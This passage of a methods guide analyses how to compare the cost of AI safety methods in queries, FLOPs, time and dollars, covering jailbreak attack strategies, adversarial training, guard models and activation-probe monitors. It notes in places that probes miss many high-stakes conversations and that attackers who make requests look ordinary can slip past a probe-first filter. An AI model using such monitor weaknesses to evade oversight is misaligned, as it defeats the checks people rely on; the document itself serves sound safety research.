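On the first set, strategy A succeeds more often within ten queries, but strategy B reaches 50% success with about half the FLOPs. Strategy A runs a second model between queries, and the query count doesn't include that model's compute. Strategy C runs the target more than a hundred times per counted query, so it needs far more FLOPs than the other two.

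The two units sometimes lead to the same conclusion. On the second set, A and B succeed almost equally often. After a further stage of training on the same model, B was better in both units on the first set, with a success rate of 90% against 79% for A.

Queries are a more useful unit than FLOPs when a company can limit how often an account uses its model. Nobody limits the queries of attackers who run an open model on their own hardware, so FLOPs are more useful in that case.

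A comparison in FLOPs can make a larger model seem more robust than it is, because each query to it takes more compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models from one family with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The compute strategy C needed to reach 50% success rose twentyfold, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, but most of this increase is explained by the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters. Strategy C's success rate within ten queries also fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger model was somewhat more resistant. Strategy B needed 2.8 times as much compute on the larger model, but its success rate barely changed, from 99% to 94%. Reporting both queries and FLOPs helps readers tell whether an attack needs more compute because the model is more resistant or because it is larger.

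It is also unclear how the published totals count the judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The paper's formula includes one judge call per query, in which a model with 8 billion parameters reads 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By the usual rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token, each call takes 29 to 35 TFLOPs. But the reported total for strategy B against the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs, which is less than a single judge call takes.

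Leaving out the judge would not explain that figure either, because ten queries to the smallest model, at the longest average response length the paper gives, take only about 3 TFLOPs. The totals therefore seem to include a judge that reads a few hundred tokens instead of about 2,000. The paper does not explain this difference, though the researchers did shorten the text they gave the judge, which may account for part of it.

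Counting the longer judge calls would add about 30 TFLOPs to every query under all three strategies. The ratio between A and B would then depend more on how many queries each needs and less on their other compute. The twofold difference between them is provisional until the accounting is clear.

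## Matching on wall-clock time or dollars

Wall-clock time and dollars come closest to measuring the practical burden of a safety method, because users have to wait for answers and laboratories have to pay for them. But both also depend on factors outside the method, such as the processor, the software, the number of other users and the provider's prices, so two careful researchers can get very different results for the same method.

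### Why equal FLOPs can take unequal time

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and runs on a processor that can fetch 4 terabytes per second from memory and perform 800 trillion FLOPs per second. (These figures are invented, but realistic for a data-centre GPU.) For each token, fetching the parameters takes 4 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.02 milliseconds, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

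Reading is much faster than writing because the model can process a whole prompt in one pass, fetching the parameters once. On the same processor, reading 1,000 tokens takes about 20 milliseconds and writing 1,000 takes about 4 seconds, for the same number of FLOPs. This is probably the main reason Ferreira and colleagues' debates took only 1.6 times as long as voting, even though they processed 3.4 times as many tokens.

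A processor can also generate many answers in parallel, using each fetched parameter for all of them. In this example, 50 answers would take little longer than one. Parallel generation doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before, as with the search steps in adversarial training or the rounds of a debate.

Small operations also carry a fixed overhead, because the software takes time to send each one to the processor. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) measured this overhead for several common networks. With small batches of short texts, the running time stayed constant however much arithmetic the network did. Widening a network's layers added FLOPs but no time, while adding layers did add time. One design that needed fewer FLOPs than the language model BERT was slower because it split the work into more operations.

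The choice of software mattered most under the same conditions. For single inputs at 16-bit precision, two systems that compile the network in advance were on average 34% and 71% faster than PyTorch, the standard research software. With large batches, the difference nearly disappeared. Fernandez and colleagues also found that the problem grows as processors get faster, because the arithmetic takes less time but the overhead does not.

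More recent hardware measurements account for some of these limits. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, rates chips for Epoch AI by their memory and communication with other chips as well as by FLOPs per second. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with chip sales and finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The time a given number of FLOPs takes therefore depends on the generation of chip as well as on the method.

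### Latency, throughput and GPU-hours

Latency and throughput can give opposite impressions of the same machine. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results that the benchmarking organization MLCommons published for one type of Nvidia system.

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all users | 804 | 48,929 |
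| Tokens per second, each user | 161 | 32 |
| Wait for the first token (90% of requests are faster) | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

The busy system produces 61 times as many tokens per second as the other, but its users wait 47 times as long for an answer to begin. A researcher who reports only "tokens per second" could be describing either system.

Latency is the right measure for claims about what a user will notice, such as that a safety check is fast enough for a live conversation. Throughput suits claims about how many people a given set of machines can serve. GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run, suit training and other work where no user is waiting for a result.

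A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If a developer draws four samples on four GPUs, latency is about the same as for one sample, but GPU-hours quadruple. If all four run on one GPU with spare capacity, both latency and GPU-hours may barely change. But on a busy server, the three extra samples use capacity that could have served other users' requests, so throughput falls.

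A new GPU does far more computation in an hour than an old one, so GPU-hours are comparable only if both methods run on the same type of GPU.

### Timing adversarial training

FLOPs are sometimes only a rough predictor of wall-clock time, as the adversarial training methods of He and colleagues show. LAT-ReFT, their variant of latent adversarial training (LAT), uses about 31.5% fewer FLOPs than LAT on Pythia and 41% fewer on Qwen. They also measured the running time and peak memory use of LAT, LAT-ReFT and continuous adversarial training (CAT).

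| Model | Method | Seconds per training step | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | CAT | 0.791 | 25.3 |
| | LAT | 0.652 | 25.4 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 0.444 | 11.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | CAT | 0.861 | 51.2 |
| | LAT | 0.647 | 56.4 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 0.565 | 14.8 |

On Pythia, LAT-ReFT took 31.8% less time than LAT, almost exactly the saving in FLOPs. On Qwen it took only 12.7% less time, although the saving in FLOPs was larger than on Pythia. These figures imply that on Qwen the processor performed about a third fewer FLOPs per second with LAT-ReFT than with LAT. He et al. attribute the gap to fixed overheads such as launching operations, synchronization and moving data in memory.

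With eight search steps each, CAT needs slightly fewer FLOPs than LAT, but in timed runs it took 21% longer on Pythia and 33% longer on Qwen. CAT's trainable add-on may be responsible, since it inserts extra small operations throughout the model. The timings may also have covered slightly different work, because He and colleagues timed the section of code that each implementation treats as its training computation.

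LAT-ReFT's clearest advantage over LAT is in memory, which neither FLOPs nor seconds measure. It needed 57% less memory on Pythia and 74% less on Qwen. With Qwen, LAT needs a large data-centre GPU, while LAT-ReFT would fit on a much cheaper 24-gigabyte card.

The spare memory could also save time. He and colleagues used the same batch size for every method on a given model, but a developer with a fixed GPU could run LAT-ReFT with larger batches, which usually use the processor more efficiently. A comparison that gives each method the largest batch that fits on the same GPU might therefore favour LAT-ReFT more than these timings do.

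### Defences that slow every response

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report the latency of AlignBeam, a defence for models that have become less safe through fine-tuning on a specialist subject. For the first few tokens of an answer, AlignBeam blends the model's predictions with those of a small, safer model. It then writes three complete answers, and a judge picks the safest.

By default, AlignBeam makes responses 4.6 to 6.6 times slower. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the average response time rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. A budget mode that writes a single answer and uses no judge takes about twice as long as the unprotected model and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

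The blending took about 30% of the total time, even though by default it usually covers only six tokens of an answer that can be 150 tokens long. Both models run for every blended token, and the software also converts the safer model's 50 most likely tokens into text and then into the other model's vocabulary. That conversion uses almost no floating-point arithmetic, so a FLOP count would not reflect the time it takes.

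The published times don't always agree with the published ratios. For a mathematics model, the average time rose from 5.6 to 25.8 seconds, a factor of 4.6, but the table gives 6.61. The table's figure may be the average of the ratios for individual requests, which can differ from the ratio of the average times. A report should state which of these it gives.

Chawla and colleagues measured several rival defences on the same type of GPU. The slowdowns below are ranges over two models and two sets of harmful requests, and the refusal rates are for one of those models.

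| Defence | Slowdown | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17.5% | 11.0% |
| Fixed opening phrase | 2.4–3.2 | 97.7% | 23.7% |
| Guard model checks the response | 3.9–5.5 | 99.4% | 34.6% |
| Guard model checks the request | 4.1–6.0 | 99.4% | 34.5% |
| AlignBeam, default | 4.6–6.6 | 94.4% | 22.3% |

Making every answer begin with a fixed phrase takes about half as long as AlignBeam and led to slightly more refusals on all four tests of harmful requests, so a developer with a tight latency limit would have reason to try it first. However, the tests detect refusals by looking for standard phrases, so an answer that opens with an apology and then complies still counts as a refusal. This may overstate the refusal rate of a method that controls the opening words.

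The guard models' times partly reflect the test set-up, because Chawla and colleagues ran them in the same three-answer system as AlignBeam for comparability. A guard that only screens the request doesn't need three answers, so it would probably be much faster on its own.

Overhead also depends on how many requests the system handles together. *DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity before each token, using up to 100 small optimization steps, and reports timings on 1,000 prompts, run first one at a time and then in batches of up to ten. RE-Control is an earlier defence of the same kind.

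| | One at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 51.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| RE-Control | 71.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| DNAlign | 123.7 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

DNAlign takes 142% longer than the unprotected model when requests are processed one at a time, and 18% longer in batches of ten. The larger figure is relevant to running the model on a personal device, and the smaller one to running it on a server with steady traffic.

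Dang and colleagues attribute the overhead to the part of the method that keeps its adjustments from disturbing harmless answers. But they also say that this part's main calculation uses under 0.1% of the total compute. The many small optimization steps are a more likely cause, since ten requests can share the steps' fixed overhead.

Sharing can't explain the whole improvement. It would cut the added time by a factor of ten at most, from 72.7 minutes to about 7.3, but the measured time was 1.9 minutes, so something else about the runs probably changed too. The result is good evidence that batching reduces DNAlign's overhead, but the size of the reduction needs a second measurement. Ten requests is also a small batch for a commercial server, and overhead could rise again once the processor has no spare capacity.

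### Adding up different kinds of cost

Dollars are the only unit here that can combine human labour, rented hardware and bought model calls. In the constructed ledgers earlier, adversarial training used 23.7 × 10^18 FLOPs and 50 hours of human work, while best-of-four sampling used 16.2 × 10^18 FLOPs and five hours. Suppose a GPU performs 400 trillion useful FLOPs per second and rents for $3 an hour, and staff earn $40 an hour.

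| | Adversarial training | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $49 | $34 |
| Human work | $2,000 | $200 |
| **Total** | **$2,049** | **$234** |

Adversarial training uses about 1.5 times as many FLOPs as best-of-four sampling but costs nearly nine times as much. Even if memory traffic slowed sampling to a tenth of the assumed speed, best-of-four would cost only $538. The comparison depends mostly on the wage and the number of hours, so the researcher should check those figures most carefully.

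The best choice of hardware can also depend on whether cost is measured in dollars or seconds. The computing centre EPCC helped to develop a benchmark that measures the cost and speed of AI agents on different processors. Its developers write in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same."

### What changes a price when the method stays the same

Companies that sell access to models usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces an example price record from March 2025 in which output costs four times as much as input. Compared with matching on FLOPs, matching on dollars therefore favours methods with many input tokens and few output tokens, such as a judge that gives a one-word verdict.

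Many providers also offer prompt caching. They store the results of processing a text and charge less when a later request begins with the same text. The discount reflects a real saving in computation, but it applies only to requests that arrive before the stored results expire.

Providers offer batch discounts to customers who can wait hours for their answers. Independent samples can all go into one batch. A debate would need a separate batch for each round, and a live safety check can't use the discount at all.

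The price also includes the provider's profit margin, which can differ between models that need the same amount of computation. A laboratory that runs its own model pays only for hardware, power and staff, so a method could be cheap for the laboratory but expensive for an outside customer.

Prices also change quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could match that score for 0.04 cents per question.

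How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and on how recently a model first reached that score. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell at a rate of about 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

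Earlier estimates vary even more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark and only a 3.2-fold fall on a different one.

Much of the fall in token prices comes from switching to newer models. When Zhu followed the same models over time, prices fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, they fell by about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

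A researcher who repeats a study a year later with the same model may therefore pay almost the same as before. Switching to the cheapest model with an equal benchmark score could cut the bill 13-fold, but a safety method may work differently on the new model. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so an equal score does not mean the new model is equally safe.

If both methods call the same model on the same day, a general price cut doesn't change the ratio of their costs. The date matters more when the two costs come from different studies. At a 13-fold annual decline, prices fall about 3.6-fold in six months, which is enough to reverse many comparisons.

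The date of a dollar comparison also matters when one of the methods relies on people. Suppose that finding a set of attacks costs $1,000 with either human testers or an automated search. A year later, the search might cost $77 if a cheaper model can do it equally well, while the human testers would probably still cost about $1,000.

### A constructed example with prompt caching

Suppose a company wants to check transcripts of an AI agent's work for unsafe actions. A typical transcript has 40,000 tokens. One method is to ask a model ten questions, such as whether the agent deleted any files without permission. For each question, the model reads the whole transcript and writes a 200-token answer. The other method is to have a model read the transcript once and write a 20,000-token review.

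The example uses hypothetical prices per million tokens: $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $8 for output. The batch discount is 50%, and the example initially assumes that it can't be combined with caching. The short questions themselves are left out.

| Pricing | Ten questions | One long review | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prices | $0.82 | $0.24 | Long review |
| With prompt caching | $0.17 | $0.24 | Ten questions |
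| With the batch discount | $0.41 | $0.12 | Long review |

Without caching, the company pays the full price for reading 400,000 tokens. With caching, it pays the full price for the first reading and a tenth of that for each of the other nine, which makes the ten questions cheaper than the review. Caching doesn't lower the price of the review, because the review reads the transcript only once.

With a matched budget of $0.24, which is what the review costs at standard prices, the company can ask two questions per transcript without caching and 17 with caching.

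The savings from caching are easily lost. If one of the nine repeat readings misses the cache, the cost of the ten questions rises to $0.24, the same as the cost of the review, and a second miss makes them more expensive. The company also has to wait for the first request to store the transcript before sending the others.

If the company can wait for batch processing, the lowest price is $0.17 for the questions, with caching, and $0.12 for the review, in a batch, so the review is again cheaper. If the provider allowed both discounts together, the questions would cost about $0.08 and would be cheaper than the review.

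The questions take less wall-clock time than the review under all of these immediate-response plans. At 100 tokens per second, the review takes 200 seconds to write. If the company sends one request first and then the other nine together, the ten answers take about four seconds plus the time to read the transcript.

### Making the comparison repeatable

For a match on time, another researcher needs to know:

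- the type and number of processors, the numerical precision and the software versions
- the batch size, or the number of requests the system was handling at once
- the lengths of the inputs and outputs, and any limit on them
- which operations the clock covered, how many runs it timed and how much they varied

He et al. report most of this. They used Nvidia H200 NVL processors at 16-bit precision, with texts of up to 512 tokens. After discarding five warm-up steps, they averaged their measurements over 100 training steps on Pythia and 50 on Qwen. Discarding the warm-up steps matters because the first few steps often include one-time preparation.

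The safest approach is to run both methods on the same machine with the same software and load. Researchers should also let each method use the optimizations a real user would have, since a careless implementation could make the competing method do worse for reasons unrelated to its design.

For a match on dollars, the report should include:

- the provider, the exact version of the model and the date
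- the number of new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, including any hidden reasoning and failed calls
- the price of each kind of token and any discounts
- GPU-hours with the hourly rent, and hours of human work with the rate of pay

The token counts and hours are more useful in the long run than the dollar total, because readers can use them to calculate what each method would cost at next year's prices or on a laboratory's own hardware.

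## Comparing a one-off training cost with a cost paid on every query

Whatever the unit of compute, comparing a one-off training cost with a per-query cost requires an estimate of the number of queries. If adversarial training takes 3 × 10^19 FLOPs in total and best-of-N sampling adds 2 × 10^14 FLOPs to each query, which method uses more compute depends on how many queries the model answers.

Dividing the one-off cost by the number of queries gives a per-query figure that depends arbitrarily on how many queries are run. For this reason, *AtlasNav* (2026), which describes a search system that indexes a document collection in advance, reports the indexing cost separately from the cost of each query.

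### The break-even volume

Let F be a method's one-off cost, q its extra cost per query and V the number of queries. Then

total cost = F + qV.

Methods A and B cost the same when F_A + q_A V = F_B + q_B V. Solving for V gives the break-even volume:

V\* = (F_A − F_B) / (q_B − q_A).

If A has the higher one-off cost and the lower per-query cost, B has the lower total cost below the break-even volume V\* and A has the lower total cost above it. If both of A's costs are higher, B has the lower total cost at every volume and there is no break-even. The one-off cost F and the per-query cost q have to be in the same unit, and the ledger determines which items belong in F.

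Published break-even volumes are often small, and a very low one is a good reason to check what F includes. *AIM* (2026) uses 137.35 million tokens on trial debates to learn what information debating models should exchange about a video. This saves 51,129 tokens per question, so the method breaks even after about 2,686 questions. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a break-even of only 28 queries, but its F includes only testing a new model on 48 questions, not training the system that uses the test results. *AtlasNav* reports break-even volumes of 469 and 151 queries against two rivals, and states that its figure for F is incomplete.

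### A constructed example

Suppose a developer can make a model with 8 billion parameters safer in one of two ways. The first is adversarial training on 100 million tokens, which takes 3.2 × 10^19 FLOPs at the 40N FLOPs per token estimated earlier. The second is to draw eight samples per query instead of one and have a judge model of the same size pick the safest. Prompts and answers are 500 tokens each, and the model processes each prompt once and reuses the result for all eight samples.

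| Extra work per query | Tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seven more samples | 3,500 | 0.56 × 10^14 |
| Judge reading eight prompts with answers | 8,000 | 1.28 × 10^14 |
| **Total** | 11,500 | **1.84 × 10^14** |

The methods use the same amount of compute at 3.2 × 10^19 / 1.84 × 10^14, or about 174,000 queries. A service with a million queries a day would pass that point in just over four hours. For a research team that runs 10,000 test queries, sampling would use about a seventeenth as much compute as training.

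The result depends heavily on what the developer does at each query.

| Alternative to adversarial training | Extra FLOPs per query | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Eight samples and a judge | 1.84 × 10^14 | 174,000 |
| The same, but the judge also reuses the prompt | 1.28 × 10^14 | 250,000 |
| Eight samples and a judge, for 1% of queries | 1.84 × 10^12 on average | 17 million |
| An internal monitor that adds 5% to each response | 8 × 10^11 | 40 million |

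The third row leaves out the compute needed to pick the 1%. The last row assumes that an ordinary response takes 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs and that training the monitor takes no compute.

### Model size against test-time compute

An influential comparison of this kind concerned capability instead of safety. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a language model that used extra compute on each mathematics question with a model about 14 times larger that simply answered. The larger model costs more to train and more to run. If it has M times the parameters, it costs M(6ND_pre + 2ND_inf), where D_pre is the number of training tokens and D_inf the number of tokens generated in use. For equal total FLOPs, the smaller model can multiply its compute per query by

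M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R = D_inf / D_pre.

Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. With M = 14, the formula gives these allowances:

| R, tokens generated per training token | Compute per query allowed to the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times its normal amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The comparison used the same two models throughout. When little use was expected, the smaller one could use so much compute on each question that it generally did better. When heavy use was expected, or on the hardest questions, the larger one was usually the better choice. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also finds that sampling's advantage over further training shrinks as tasks get harder, and that sampling needs a good judge.

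*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to training a model that will be sampled repeatedly. It limits both training compute, 6ND, and compute per token served, 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of samples. Within both limits, small models trained on unusually large amounts of text did best. On one reasoning test, a model with 37 million parameters solved 57.9% of the problems, compared with 18.4% for the best model trained with the conventional ratio of text to parameters.

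Those scores count a problem as solved if any sample is correct, but the budget leaves out the compute needed to find the correct sample. The formula also leaves out query volume, because it limits training compute and compute per query separately. Roberts and colleagues note that earlier work by Sardana and colleagues did include total query volume, but only for models that answer each query once. A developer choosing between safety training and repeated sampling needs to account for both the total number of queries and the number of samples per query.

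Some researchers estimate a general exchange rate between training and inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) finds that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). However, the paper's example token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ only 14-fold. The rate also varies between capability tests, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for safety.

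*Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares a 4-billion-parameter model trained further on logical reasoning with the original model. With majority voting over 16 samples per problem, the original reached similar accuracy but used 6.6 times as many tokens as the trained model. The token counts give the difference in q, the compute used per query, at roughly equal accuracy. Dividing the training compute by that difference would give the number of queries needed to break even.

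### Monitors that reuse the model's own computation

The safety methods that add the least compute per query use a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes small networks that attach to a language model and use its activations. Some of these adapters classify text as safe or unsafe, and others steer the model's answers. A separate guard model as large as the original would double the FLOPs per query.

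| Adapter | Purpose | Added FLOPs | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Classify | close to 0% | not measured |
| Small layers beside the model | Classify | 0.18% | not measured |
| Reduced copy of the whole model | Classify | 0.77% | about 5% |
| Copy of the last two layers | Steer answers | 6.28% | about 7% |

The reduced copy adds about seven times as much in time as in FLOPs, although Krishna and colleagues had not optimized it for speed.

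Lower overhead can mean weaker detection. Krishna and colleagues score classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the reduced copy matched or beat the full-size guard on all four tests. On another model, the reduced copy scored slightly lower than the guard. On that same model, the linear probe scored 0.62 at detecting factual errors in summaries, while the guard scored 0.92.

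The reduced copy also requires substantial one-off training. Krishna and colleagues first trained it to imitate the original model on up to 5.2 billion tokens, which took one and a half to two days on eight GPUs. Running the original over that much text takes about 7 × 10^19 FLOPs, more than twice the compute used for adversarial training in the constructed example. If a developer had to do this step, adversarial training would use less compute at every query volume, unless the compute for the step were split across several safety classifiers.

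*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced SIREN, which takes less compute to set up. SIREN finds the units in each layer whose activations best predict harmful content and passes those activations to a small classifier. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it has 14 million trainable parameters and took six GPU-hours to train. Its average score on seven benchmarks was 86.7, compared with 83.4 for a guard built from the same model.

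Jiao and colleagues estimate that guard models need about four times as much compute as SIREN. They count one forward pass for SIREN and four for the guard, on the assumption that the guard writes at least four tokens, as in "Safety: Unsafe". Their formula charges 2N for each written token but leaves out the 2N for each of the 128 tokens the guard has to read first. Including the reading changes the comparison:

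| Source of SIREN's activations | SIREN, FLOPs | Guard, FLOPs | Guard divided by SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN runs its own 4-billion-parameter model | 1.02 × 10^12 | 1.05 × 10^12 | 1.02 |
| The deployed model has already computed them | about 2.8 × 10^7 | 1.05 × 10^12 | about 37,000 |

The saving is therefore very large if the activations already exist and negligible if they don't. The number of tokens the guard writes hardly matters once the compute for reading is included. Under the published formula, though, writing only one token would remove the guard's entire fourfold disadvantage. Guards can work this way. Krishna and colleagues, for example, scored theirs on the probability that its first token would be "Yes".

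### When activations are free

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use about a million times less compute than monitors based on language models. They assume that obtaining the activations takes no extra compute because the deployed model computes them anyway. This assumption is reasonable for a developer that probes its own model. A company that buys answers through another developer's API usually has no access to the activations, so it would have to run a second model to probe.

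Even a developer may need special software to read a model's internal states. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) notes that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, doesn't give access to important ones. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measures how much copying every layer's activations out of the GPU slows a model down. With one add-on, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token. A purpose-built library added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests a second.

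Copying every layer is a demanding test, and a monitor built into the serving system can add much less overhead. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes such a monitor and times it with 1 to 32 simultaneous requests. The monitor added less than 0.5% to the time per output token and 0.9% to 2.3% to the time before the first token. Reusing activations also saves memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small model with probes needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes, while the same model with a separate guard needed up to 22.8 gigabytes.

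On these measurements, obtaining activations takes almost no extra compute if the developer controls the model and builds the monitor into the serving software. Otherwise, a comparison should include the compute needed to obtain them.

### Using costly measures on selected queries

A common objection to expensive safety measures is that developers who adopt them will lose customers to cheaper competitors. The objection is weaker if only a few queries need the expensive treatment. If screening costs s per query, and a share p of queries then gets a treatment that costs c, the average extra cost is

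q = s + pc.

A safety measure that multiplies a query's compute by 100 adds 99 times the normal amount. If it is applied to only one query in a thousand, and selecting those queries takes no compute, the average compute per query rises by only 9.9%.

Screening usually takes compute, sometimes more than the treatment does. In the constructed example, giving 1% of queries eight samples and a judge gave a break-even volume of 17 million queries. That volume falls to about 12 million if the 5% monitor picks those queries, and to about 3.3 million if a separate 8-billion-parameter guard reads every prompt.

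*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for blocking requests for help with dangerous weapons. An earlier version added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. In a later two-stage version, a small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a second classifier that used three times as much compute per exchange. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the two classifiers' combined compute, because it ran on every exchange.

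Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a probe on the model's activations, which sent 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the formula gives 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange with the small classifier and about 0.055 with the probe. That is close to the eightfold reduction they report. They put the total reduction at about 40-fold compared with running a single large classifier on all traffic.

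Selective treatment misses any dangerous query that the developer fails to recognize. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The best monitor based on a language model caught 55%.

Suppose these rates hold for a service where one query in a thousand is dangerous. Out of a million queries, the probe would correctly flag 430 and wrongly flag 9,990. If each flagged query then used 100 times as much compute, the average compute per query would roughly double, compared with a 9.9% rise if the probe flagged exactly the dangerous queries. The other 570 dangerous queries would still get no extra protection. A looser threshold would catch more of them but would also flag many more harmless queries.

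McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter, with a language model checking the cases where the probe is least certain. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a similar system on requests for help with cyberattacks. Consulting the language model on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either method alone, though the error bars were wide. But probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and training on long prompts took more than ten times as much compute. The system also did little to stop attackers who adapted to it. If an attacker makes a dangerous request look ordinary to the probe, the language model never checks it.

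Danger is easier to recognize in an action than in the wording of a request. A company can require every money transfer by an AI agent to go through the more expensive system, much as it limits which employees can use its bank account. That rule needs no classifier, but it protects only against dangers the company has foreseen.

### What the formula leaves out

F may not be a one-off cost. If a developer replaces its model four times a year and repeats the adversarial training each time, the training needs 174,000 queries per release to break even, or nearly 700,000 a year. Probes usually need retraining too, because a new model has different activations, while a separate judge may work unchanged. Methods that update a model with less compute would lower the break-even volume. *EnchTable* (2025) transfers safety training to models that developers have adapted for other tasks. This took 395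 seconds in one test, compared with 18,112 seconds for a standard form of safety training.

Developers often have to choose before they know how many queries there will be. *OpenJarvis* (2026) spends $15.60 per benchmark on finding a good set-up for a personal assistant, and assumes 100 or 200 queries a day. It concludes that the search isn't worth the cost for deployments shorter than about a month. Developers who publish a model's weights may never learn how many queries other people run. If a report gives F and q separately, each user can work out the total for their own number of queries.

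Safety training can also change how much compute an ordinary response uses, so q_A may not be zero. *SAFEPATH* (2025) found that training a reasoning model to directly refuse harmful requests made it reason less on other tasks. Its responses took less time but were less accurate. A comparison of compute alone would count the shorter reasoning as a saving.

The break-even volume is useful only if both methods make the model about equally safe. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), best-of-N sampling approached the results of safety training without matching them. A researcher can look for the number of samples that reaches the same level of safety, then calculate q. In the constructed example, the break-even volume would be about 364,000 if four samples were enough and 85,000 if sixteen were needed. If no number of samples reaches that level of safety,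 there is no break-even volume to report.

F and q don't include lost usefulness either. Krishna and colleagues gave a model standard safety training, which reduced its score for harmful answers from 0.58 to 0.04 but also lowered its score on a test of conversation from 7.07 to 6.37. When they instead used adapters to steer the model only on inputs that a classifier judged unsafe, the harm score was again 0.04, but the conversation score fell only to 6.89. The adapters added less than 2% to the compute per query. A developer might well accept that extra compute to keep the model more useful, even at query volumes where standard training would use less compute in total.

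Some of the lost usefulness shows up as extra compute when users repeat refused queries. If adversarial training makes the model wrongly refuse 5% of queries, and each of those users asks once more and gets a full answer, the repeats add at most 5% to the average compute per query. At 5%, they add at least as much compute per query as the internal monitor in the constructed example. Adversarial training would then never make up for its one-off training compute relative to the monitor, whereas without the repeats it breaks even at 40 million queries.

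## Choosing the unit and testing whether the verdict depends on it

A complete ledger gives several totals for each method, and the researcher has to choose which to hold equal based on the claim the comparison is meant to support.

| Claim | Unit of matching | What the rival receives |
|---|---|---|
| The idea works, and the gain is not just extra computation | FLOPs | The same total FLOPs, including attack searches and judge calls |
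| This data teaches safety better than that data | Training tokens | The same number of tokens and the same training method |
| The method is fast enough for a live product | Latency at a stated load | The same waiting time on the same machine |
| The method is worth buying | Dollars at a stated number of queries | The same total bill |

Matching methods in one unit of compute supports only claims about that unit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* matches only the number of training updates, so its results can show that an auditor helps for a fixed number of updates, but not that the auditor is worth the compute it uses.

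*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) makes a claim that fits its unit of compute well. The paper gives each safety training method 30 minutes on one GPU and measures how often harmful requests in ten languages still succeed. The new method did best with both models on both test sets, although it takes longer per pass through the data than the other methods. The paper claims only that the new method performs better at that time budget, and notes that a general claim about speed would need results at several budgets.

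*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests AI agents on computer security tasks and caps the dollar cost of each run, which suits a claim about value for money. It also records tokens and reports the cost per solved task. A single run with a high cap shows whether the agent would have succeeded under any lower cap, so each run gives results for many budgets. But the agents were not told their budgets, and an agent told that it had little to spend might do better at the low caps than these results suggest.

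### The case for one common unit

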